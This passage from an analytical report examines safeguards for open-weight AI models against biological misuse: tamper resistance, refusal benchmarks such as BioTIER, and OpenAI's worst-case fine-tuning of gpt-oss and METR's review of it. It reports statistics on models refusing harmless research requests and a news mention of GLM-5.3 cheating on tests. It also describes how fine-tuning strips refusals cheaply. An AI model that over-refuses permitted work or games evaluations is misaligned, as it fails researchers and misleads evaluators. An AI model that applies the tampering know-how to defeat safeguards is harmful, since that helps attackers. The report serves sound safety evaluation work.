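Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer idea, which is to steer hazardous knowledge into a small part of the weights during training and delete that part before release. The developer could then keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. Like filtering, this method cannot be added to a finished model, so the developer has to plan ahead.

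*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how well refusals withstand tampering. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 settings for each combination. It counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less, since a badly damaged model might agree to everything and still be no use to an attacker. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering. Under its most effective attack, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful and convincing answers. The tests measured whether models kept refusing, so the results do not apply to filtering.

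### What a durability figure means

Researchers express durability in steps, data, computation or money. Steps are easy to count, but they are hard to compare across studies because the data and chip time per step vary. One step covered about 30,000 tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and about 262,000 in the protein study. Wei and colleagues needed about 29 chip-hours for 2,000 steps on Evo 2, while Maiwald and colleagues estimate that 10,000 steps on a *Deep Ignorance* model of similar size took about 10 chip-hours.

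The amount of data is more informative when suitable data is scarce. The amount of computation accounts for the model's size. Dividing it by a chip's working speed gives the hours needed, and multiplying those hours by the rental price gives the cost in dollars. That cost is the easiest measure to understand, but it goes out of date as chips get cheaper and usually leaves out the attacker's skill and the time spent collecting data.

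A safeguard can seem stronger or weaker depending on whether an attack is measured in training steps or in dollars. *Deep Ignorance* reports 10,000 steps of fine-tuning as the longest attack that its models withstood. Maiwald and colleagues treat the same number as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. The two papers describe the result of that run differently, but it is cheap either way. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a good set of texts to train on and knows how to fine-tune a model. For a filtered language model, getting the texts and the skill may be harder than paying for the run, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for data would hold an attacker back.

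Every durability figure also depends on the attack used to measure it. When an attack succeeds, the effort it took is an upper limit on the effort needed, because someone else may find an easier way. When an attack fails, one that uses other data, other settings or a different kind of change to the model might still work. For example, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood long fine-tuning, but direct interference with their internal states was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test. The team speculates that this interference taught the models to guess better, since it did not work on the harder version of the test.

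Testing every possible attack is impractical, and Casper and colleagues say researchers do not yet know which ones they could safely leave out. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each kind of tampering and defeated all 21 models. If a model had survived, a setting they hadn't tried might still have defeated it.

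## Refusing a request and being unable to fulfil it

A misuse probe is a test request that asks a model for help it should not give. Evaluators can use probes to measure the model's willingness (whether it refuses), its ability (whether its help would be correct and useful if it agreed), or the whole service (the model plus any filters its operator runs around it). People often quote a single score without saying which of these it measures.

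For a hosted model, the behaviour of the service matters most. A user with a private copy of an open-weight model can remove both the filters and the refusals, so the model's ability matters much more in that case.

### Two scores of zero

One of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. A language model marks the answers against detailed rubrics. Wallace and colleagues report that the public version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. They then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology and web browsing. The copy scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

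The first score contained no information about whether gpt-oss could give an attacker useful information, so it is not evidence that the model couldn't. The difference between the two scores reflects both the removal of refusals and the extra biology training the copy received. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to the absence of refusals and partly to better skills.

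Most of the other biology tests use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills to dangerous work. The released model seldom refused these, so its scores on them better reflect its ability. A model that does not refuse can still perform worse than an expert. Even the modified copy scored below the expert baseline of 54% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The same study also reports a score of zero caused by inability rather than refusal. gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, but it failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints. Removing refusals would not have changed that result. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3, a newer open model, 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none of them but completed only three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

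A simple formula explains both zeros. Suppose evaluators send a model N dangerous requests. It refuses a share r of them, and a share a of its answers to the rest are correct and useful. The number of useful answers is then

N × (1 − r) × a

This is zero if the model refuses everything (r = 1) or if its answers are never useful (a = 0). Removing the refusals sets r to 0 and leaves N × a. The table applies the formula to two invented models and 100 requests.

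| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 90 | 40 |
| Share of answers that are useful | 70% | 20% |
| Useful answers as released | 7 | 12 |
| Useful answers with refusals removed | 70 | 20 |

Model A looks safer if we rank the models by refusals, and as released it gives less dangerous help. Once someone removes the refusals, it gives more than three times as much dangerous help as Model B. The example assumes that removing refusals does not damage the model and that each model would do as well on the requests it refuses as on those it answers. Either assumption could be wrong, so evaluators who want to know a model's ability have to modify it and test it again.

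Refusals can also hide ability in only one part of a test. In *ABC-Bench*, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused on every attempt when asked to evade DNA synthesis screening. On a task about programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 refused at all. Counting refusals as failures and averaging the tasks would have understated the models' ability mainly on the more dangerous task.

### How BioTIER is built

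A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of requests for which the evaluators have decided in advance whether a model should answer. SecureBio's BioTIER, published in July 2026, has 542 of them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 specialists with PhDs wrote every request by hand and put it through three rounds of review. They sorted the requests into three sets:

| Set | Requests | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
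|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Nobody, except vetted specialists who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge that has legitimate uses but notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

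Without the harmless set, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Ten of the set's 24 themes are close to dangerous subjects, because that is where a model is most likely to misjudge a request. The specialists also varied the tone, length and directness of the requests, and deliberately avoided naming a pathogen in some of them. This makes it harder for a model to do well by reacting to alarming words.

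Marshall and colleagues sent each request to each model ten times. They counted a refusal if the service reported that a filter had blocked the request. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the answer contained the specific thing requested. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer, but general information that avoided the question counted as a refusal.

Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so BioTIER measures willingness to answer rather than ability. Where an operator runs filters, it measures the behaviour of the whole service. It does not cover jailbreaks, languages other than English, or repeated requests after a refusal.

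### What 52 models refused

The evaluators tested 52 models and combined the first two sets, since an ordinary user should get no answer to either. Refusal rates on these 398 requests ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted one. All the open models were in the lower half. Among them, the larger gpt-oss model refused the most (47.1%), followed by the smaller gpt-oss (37.1%) and GLM-5.2 (33.4%). Kimi K2.6 refused less than 30%.

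Open release does not explain all of this gap. OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%, almost the same share as the larger gpt-oss, and Claude Sonnet 4, also hosted, refused only 28.1%. A newer open model has since done better than any in the July results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER refusal rates of 62.9% on the catastrophe set and 67.3% on the dual-use set for Beam, the first open model from the AI company Reflection. These are the developer's own figures. Beam refused a slightly smaller share of the more dangerous requests, which a combined score would have hidden.

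A high overall score can also hide a weakness on one theme. For each of the four models that refused most, the same theme made up 42% to 45% of the dangerous requests the model answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request on that theme. Marshall and colleagues withheld its name for safety reasons.

Scores for hosted models can also change without notice. Marshall and colleagues retested four of them in early July, a few weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the Gemini increase to new filtering at Google's API. A downloaded model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a refusal score for an unmodified private copy should stay valid for longer.

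### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should answer. It was uncommon on BioTIER, where most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most dangerous requests, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests it refused were mostly in themes close to dangerous subjects.

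Youden's J, a statistic originally used for medical tests, combines both kinds of error. It is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses, so a model that refused everything or answered everything would score zero. On BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 96.4 − 23.7, or about 73 points. Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer dangerous requests, 94.9%, but scores at least 81 because it answered more of the harmless ones. The larger gpt-oss scores about 46, and it lost nearly all of the other points by answering dangerous requests.

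*RefusalBench* (2026) uses the same statistic on a different kind of test. Its requests come in groups of three that describe the same task and differ only in the biological target and its level of risk, so any difference in how a model responds should be due to the risk and not the wording. Stephen Turner's newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* summarises the results for 19 models. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessor, because its refusals of harmless requests rose from 33% to 77% while it refused no more of the dual-use ones.

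BioTIER also found that Opus 4.7 refused too much, but at a rate of about 21%, far below 77%. Two careful tests can therefore give very different results for the same model, depending on which harmless requests they include. The company behind *RefusalBench* sells AI tools for biology, as Turner points out, so it has an interest in showing that refusals obstruct research. He still finds the benchmark's design hard to dismiss.

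### When refusals follow keywords

BioTIER consists of questions, but scientists increasingly give AI agents whole tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether models refuse such tasks appropriately. It has 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks, which look like ordinary research but contain a hidden biological hazard. A model should do the routine tasks and refuse the hazardous ones.

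LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gives results for 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% of attempts at routine tasks, and from 1% to 62% of attempts at hazardous ones.

LatchBio, which helped to build the benchmark, attributes this to the wording of the tasks. The routine tasks were full of terms that filters detect, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the people who wrote the hazardous tasks had avoided obvious warning signs. A safeguard that reacts to such terms wrongly blocks a vaccine researcher who has to use them, and it lets through a hazardous request that avoids them or has its hazard in an attached file.

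The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. LatchBio points to a correlation of 0.91 between refusals of routine and hazardous tasks, but we would expect a similar figure if some models were stricter than others about everything. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is more convincing evidence. For GPT-5.5, most of these refusals came from the API filter, which blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused another 4%.

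Models do not depend entirely on keywords, though. *ABC-Bench* disguised the purpose of its screening-evasion task, and the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models recognised it and refused. LatchBio also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine work rose to 20%, so greater general caution may explain some of the improvement. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many tasks before the models could consider them.

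### Why results for GLM-5.2 differ

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports this result and SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks. SaferAI ran the tests through Z.ai's own API, so any filters on that service did not block the tasks either.

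GLM-5.2 did refuse some requests in other tests. On BioTIER, it refused a third of the dangerous requests. CAISI gave a downloaded copy 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it refused none of them.

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 reacts to openly stated bad intentions and seldom to dangerous work without them. CAISI reaches a similar conclusion about its cyber results. This is a serious weakness for biology because an attacker doesn't need to mention an attack. But dual-use tasks also have legitimate uses, so performing one for a qualified scientist is not necessarily wrong. SaferAI's zero is strong evidence that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not interfere with these tasks. How much harm that allows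 depends on the tasks and how well the model did them.

### What refusal rates are worth for open models

Turner concludes from *RefusalBench* and a smaller study that refusal rate is "close to noise as a safety signal". The smaller study, a weekend project, found that one small open model refused 65 of 75 requests in one text format and none in another. So a refusal rate can depend on test details unrelated to biology. Neither study had been peer-reviewed, and Turner advises readers to weigh them with that in mind.

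His conclusion is about right for a determined attacker with a private copy. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic found people could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities. CAISI describes its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts. An attacker who can change the weights gains little or nothing from choosing a model that refuses 5% of requests over one that refuses 60%.

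A less skilled person could avoid refusals by switching models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous requests at least some of the time, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Refusals in the most capable open models can still keep a casual user from getting answers that only those models would get right. DeepSeek-V3.1 is older and weaker, so its answers may be wrong more often, and BioTIER did not check them.

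Refusal rates are also informative about copies of the model that other companies host. Unless the host adds its own filters, a 33% refusal rate means that someone who types a dangerous question into the service will usually get an answer.

Finally, a refusal rate is evidence of how much care the developer took. Refusal training is a standard step, and Beam's results suggest that an open model can refuse far more than most of its competitors do. A developer that releases a capable model with a rate near 5% has either not tested for the problem or decided not to fix it. A high rate is weaker evidence, since a developer can train a model to refuse well without examining what it could do once its refusals are removed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends reporting a model's ability, its safety behaviour and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one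 safety score. For gpt-oss, that would mean publishing the 0.0 alongside the modified copy's score.

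## Testing the model an attacker could make

In worst-case testing, a developer or an outside evaluator changes a model as a capable attacker might and then tests the modified version. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and its modified copy beat human experts on a test where the released model had scored zero. Before gpt-oss, according to Wallace and colleagues, developers such as Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of their open models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

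### The argument for worst-case testing

The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has the weights can change them, and so can remove safeguards or add harmful skills.
2. The developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.
3. Before release, the developer should therefore find out how dangerous a model someone could make from this one at a plausible cost.

People who work on open models widely accept the conclusion. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such tests "a necessary step" for open release. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also holds that a worst-case assessment has to cover malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

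There is plenty of evidence that people change the weights of open models. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on defending refusals, cites an audit of public model sites that found over 8,600 models with altered safeguards, from 1,300 accounts. More than half were in a format suited to ordinary home computers, and people had downloaded them tens of millions of times. The audit is good evidence that people remove refusals, but it does not show that anyone has trained an open model to be better at making biological weapons, which takes more skill and which few people have a motive to do. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could also gain this ability by accident, since training it for ordinary science may improve the same skills.

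Publishing a model too early is a worse mistake than waiting too long, because a developer can still release a hosted model later but cannot recall a published one. Waiting has a downside too, because researchers and defenders go without the model in the meantime. Tests also have to allow for future attackers, since published weights cannot be withdrawn as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Defences can improve as well, and Tse and colleagues suggest taking them into account. If DNA suppliers screened their orders more thoroughly, for example, a model that was too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable the next.

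### What counts as a plausible cost

Most of the difficulty is in the words "at a plausible cost". Let D(m) be how dangerous the model is after a modification m, and let c(m) be what that modification costs. For an attacker with a budget B, the worst case is

W(B) = the largest D(m) among all modifications with c(m) ≤ B

W(B) never falls as the budget rises, so a developer who assumes an attacker with less money can get a more reassuring answer. Testers cannot find W(B) exactly because they can try only some of the possible modifications, so the most dangerous model they make gives a lower bound. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving an upper bound on what a model could do, which is true only if the testers are better at tampering than any likely attacker. OpenAI tried to meet that condition by using its most effective training methods.

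Estimates of the cost of modifying a model differ widely, partly because they refer to different modifications. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early study in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend over $1 million.

To choose between such figures, we need to know who would modify the model and who would use it. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. Most people are in the first group, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But a professional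 team can publish its modified copy, which ordinary users can then use. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable group that would share its modified model.

A low budget for removing refusals is clearly plausible, since thousands of models with altered safeguards are already public. A budget in the millions is harder to judge. A state weapons programme could afford it but would already have its own scientists and would have little reason to share the model. A biology company might spend as much on legitimate training and then publish the weights.

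OpenAI also assumed that the attacker could not build an equally capable model from scratch, since someone who could would gain little from the release. The line between attackers who can and cannot do this is less clear than it sounds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, well within a seven-figure budget. An attacker with that budget would mainly lack the expertise, the data and the money for all the failed attempts that come before a successful training run.

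A model's size also affects who can modify it. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes even in compressed form, so it would need at least 18 such chips just to hold the weights, and more to train them further. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. This is reasonable for modifying the model but less so for using the result, because anyone can rent chips for a few hours, and a hosting company may offer a modified copy.

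### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published its study in August 2025, together with the two gpt-oss models. It tested only the larger, more capable one. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars.

Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of modification. One trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. The other also trained it to do better at biology and at using a web browser. (A parallel version for cyber attacks received training on security exercises instead.)

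Evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Besides modifying the weights, they can give the model tools, let it reason for longer or let it try again. OpenAI used the model's highest reasoning setting and gave it web access, while blocking sites that contained the answers. It also asked many copies of the model the same question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score on the one biology test for which it reported results.

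Repeated attempts can help an attacker more when the attacker can tell which one worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues adjusted the formula for this and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a copied program for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. Repetition helps much less in biology, because checking a single answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

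OpenAI compared the modified model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of its own hosted model, o3, that was trained not to refuse. This version of o3 represented what an attacker might get out of a hosted model by using jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

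### What the modified model could do

The table shows OpenAI's four main biology tests. "Open rivals" means the three open models above.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts, below o3, level with open rivals within the margin of error |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that normally require contacts or experience in the field | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below experts, one point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
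| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failure in protocols that are not available online | 36.4% | Below experts and o3, clearly above open rivals |

The expert scores are of different kinds. On TroubleshootingBench, a score of 36.4% put a scientist in the top fifth of the 12 who took the test. The equivalent score on Tacit Knowledge was 63%, and every model beat it. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI calls 54% the top-fifth score in the study but the experts' consensus score in the model card. This discrepancy makes little difference to the result, because the models also scored below the median expert's 42%.

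SecureBio ran four more tests, on working with pathogens, general laboratory methods, solving problems in virology, and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also had specialists question the model by hand and gave it longer design tasks. OpenAI reports that, across all this work, SecureBio found the modified model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

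OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology, even after the modifications. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. In the version of their study accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they say the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

### Weaknesses of the study

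OpenAI did not modify the rival open models or give all of them the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look stronger by comparison, so it does not undermine the claim that gpt-oss added little. But the rivals' scores are not worst-case results. Someone who put the same effort into DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 might have made a more dangerous model than the versions OpenAI tested.

The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss instead of the version OpenAI released. Wallace and colleagues say the two had similar abilities, so this is a minor problem, but it makes small differences hard to interpret. On Tacit Knowledge, for example, the modified model beat o3 by one point in the study, while o3 scored higher in OpenAI's model card. Some of the results have margins of error several points wide, so a one-point lead for either model is weak evidence that it is better.

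Future attackers may also get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training data was limited, that the software around the model was basic, and that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that simple changes, such as training on a few examples, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. The highest capability measured in August 2025 may therefore be lower than what attackers can get from the same weights in 2026.

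OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, so it too was probably below High. This conclusion is only as reliable as the judgement about o3, which was close to the threshold. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The result also does not extend to the much stronger open models of 2026. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

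A more general weakness is that a developer who tests its own model has a reason to want a low score. If the testers train the modified copy badly, the model will look safe, and outsiders may not be able to tell a failed attempt from a real limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI's results are more credible because the modifications clearly worked. Refusals almost disappeared, and several scores rose substantially. OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine its methods.

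### METR's review

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of three outside reviewers, with SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR first received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and records of tests on a modified version of the hosted model o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers at a one-hour meeting. METR did not modify gpt-oss.

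OpenAI accepted recommendations only about bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether to release the model. The review also left out attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights, which is one of the more plausible ways for a much more capable copy to become public.

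METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but METR removed a passage about OpenAI's risk thresholds that compared the published study with the earlier draft, because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. METR's main remaining criticism was also about those thresholds.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using. Whether a model was classified as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was reliable, and OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and ran the models again. At METR's request, it also trained the modified copy on material closer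 to ProtocolQA and reported refusals separately from failures of ability. These changes made the study better evidence about the worst case.

OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. It first told METR that it makes a "holistic" judgement based on test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers therefore cannot check whether a few more points on ProtocolQA, where the modified gpt-oss scored below experts, would have changed OpenAI's decision.

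### Nine recommendations or eight

According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. But METR's table lists only eight: five on elicitation, two on additional tests and one request for information.

The two counts probably differ because of the recommendation about clear criteria for High. METR classifies it as partially addressed and does not count it. OpenAI lists "preparedness criteria" among the recommendations it implemented, saying it clarified the criteria and explained why it kept ProtocolQA. Counting that item as adopted would bring METR's total to nine.

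The documents leave the exact count uncertain. OpenAI's model card gives totals for all the reviewers together, reporting that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. This nine is a different figure from the earlier one because it covers more than one reviewer. The card also describes ten changes, not 11, and does not identify who asked for each. The important disagreement is whether OpenAI explained its threshold clearly enough. METR has the better case, because OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not disclose the score that would matter.

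### Who can run such tests

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the outside experts reviewed the company's methods instead of repeating the experiment because large-scale worst-case tests need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. This reason is plausible, but the arrangement leaves the most demanding tests to the companies that want to release the models. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release.

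The full version of the test is easiest for the developer, which already has the weights, the training software and people who know the model. The developer can also run it before release, when the result can still change its plans. An outside group can modify the model before release only if the developer shares the weights or provides another way to train it. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough money can run the test, but the result can then inform only later releases and society's defences.

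Government institutes could do some of this work, if they have the time. Kimi K3 launched on Moonshot's servers on 16 July 2026, and when UK AISI and CAISI assessed its cyber capabilities, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Eleven days is a short time to modify and test a model of that size. Z.ai allowed more time with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company gave access first to vetted security partners, then to more users through its API, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

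Nobody can try every modification, so each developer has to choose which ones to test. Casper and colleagues worry that without common standards, developers will choose tests that superficial safeguards can pass. Tse and colleagues suggest the heaviest testing for releases that exceed the best hosted models and simpler evaluations for those well behind. They also recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, methods or tools change substantially, so small updates would not require a full retest.

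### What a cheaper test would show

A developer that cannot afford OpenAI's full test can still learn a lot from a smaller one. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the modified biology model to removing refusals and adding a web browser, and less to the specialist biology training. For gpt-oss, a test with only those two changes would therefore have come fairly close to the full result.

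The table compares four levels of testing, using the groups of attackers described by Tse and colleagues.

| What evaluators test | Attacker it represents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released model, using prompts and jailbreaks | An ordinary user without a modified copy | Abilities that refusals still hide |
| A copy with its refusals removed | A skilled developer, or anyone who downloads that developer's copy | Abilities that depend on tools or further training |
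| The same copy with web browsing and other tools | A skilled developer or a small team | Knowledge missing from the weights, and skills that need specialist training |
| A copy with further training in biology | A professional team or a well-resourced actor | Better data and methods, including ones that appear later |

Any company that can train a large model should be able to test a copy with its refusals removed. This would also prevent the most misleading result, a low score that only reflects refusals. If the copy already performs at a dangerous level, the developer does not need to run the more expensive test.

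A good result from the cheaper test is harder to interpret. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use, which left less room for improvement. A model with less of this training might gain more from an attacker's work. The cheaper test could also badly underestimate the risk from a model trained on strictly filtered data. The model would seem ignorant of dangerous biology once its refusals were removed, but further training might restore some of the missing knowledge. Developers who rely on filtering therefore especially need the more expensive test. This problem was smaller for gpt-oss because OpenAI's partial filtering of its data had made little difference.

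Evaluators can make any version of this test more informative by reporting how thoroughly they modified the model and what it cost. The refusal rate after modification shows whether the safeguards were gone. A graph of scores during training shows whether the model was still improving when the testers stopped. The cost of the work would let readers judge which attackers could repeat it. OpenAI gave a budget for its hypothetical attacker, but its model card left estimates of the actual cost for later.

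### Keeping the modified model secure

In worst-case testing, a developer trains the kind of dangerous model that an attacker might make. If someone stole a copy trained to help with biological threats, they would benefit from the developer's staff, data and computing without paying for them. They could also publish the copy for anyone to use.

OpenAI did not release its modified versions of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms. They judged that their description gave attackers little help and that openness about the process was worth the risk. In its account of outside testing, OpenAI says that access to non-refusing models requires strict security. The specialist training data and records of the model's answers should be handled with the same care, since either could help an attacker who doesn't have the weights.

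How much protection a modified copy of the model needs depends on what the testers did to it. Once the model is public, a copy that has only lost its refusals adds little danger, because other people will soon make and share their own. A copy with expert biology training still needs protection, because few people could reproduce it. Before release, both kinds of copy and the original weights need protection, because the developer may see the results and decide not to publish the model.

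Security also makes the results harder to check. Other researchers cannot examine OpenAI's modified model, and the published description is too general for them to repeat the training exactly. A trusted outside group could test the modified model on the developer's machines, so the developer would not have to share the weights. SecureBio's evaluation of the modified gpt-oss shows that a developer can give outsiders access to such a model without publishing it.

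## Handling requests about pathogen enhancement and other prohibited subjects

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Examples include a working protocol for making a virus more dangerous, or even a brief statement of which of several lines of research would succeed. Testing how a model responds to dangerous requests can create this kind of information, because the test requires realistic questions and the model may answer them.

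The risk is greatest with prohibited categories, the types of request that a developer's policy requires the model to refuse. Pathogen enhancement is the main example here, but evaluators can handle other subjects in much the same way. For instance, SecureBio plans to extend its refusal benchmark, BioTIER, to chemical, radiological and nuclear subjects.

### How government policies define pathogen enhancement

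Pathogen enhancement means changing a disease-causing organism to make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily. US policies define it in more detail because they determine which experiments the government will fund. They often use the term "gain-of-function research", which covers any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, though only some of that work is dangerous.

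The United States Government (2024) set out one definition in a policy on dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. Executive Order 14292 introduced another in May 2025, the month that policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July 2026.

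| Text | What it defines | Consequence for federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy | A "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential": one that could spread uncontrollably among people because experiments made it more transmissible, more harmful or better at escaping immunity | Extra review by the research institution and the funding agency |
| 2025 executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research": work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or more able to cause disease | Suspension |
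| 2026 policy | "Dangerous gain-of-function research": work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Prohibition |

The seven outcomes are:

- making an agent more harmful;
- interfering with immunity or vaccines;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
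- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

An experiment meets the definition only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy says these may include an information hazard, but does not define the term.

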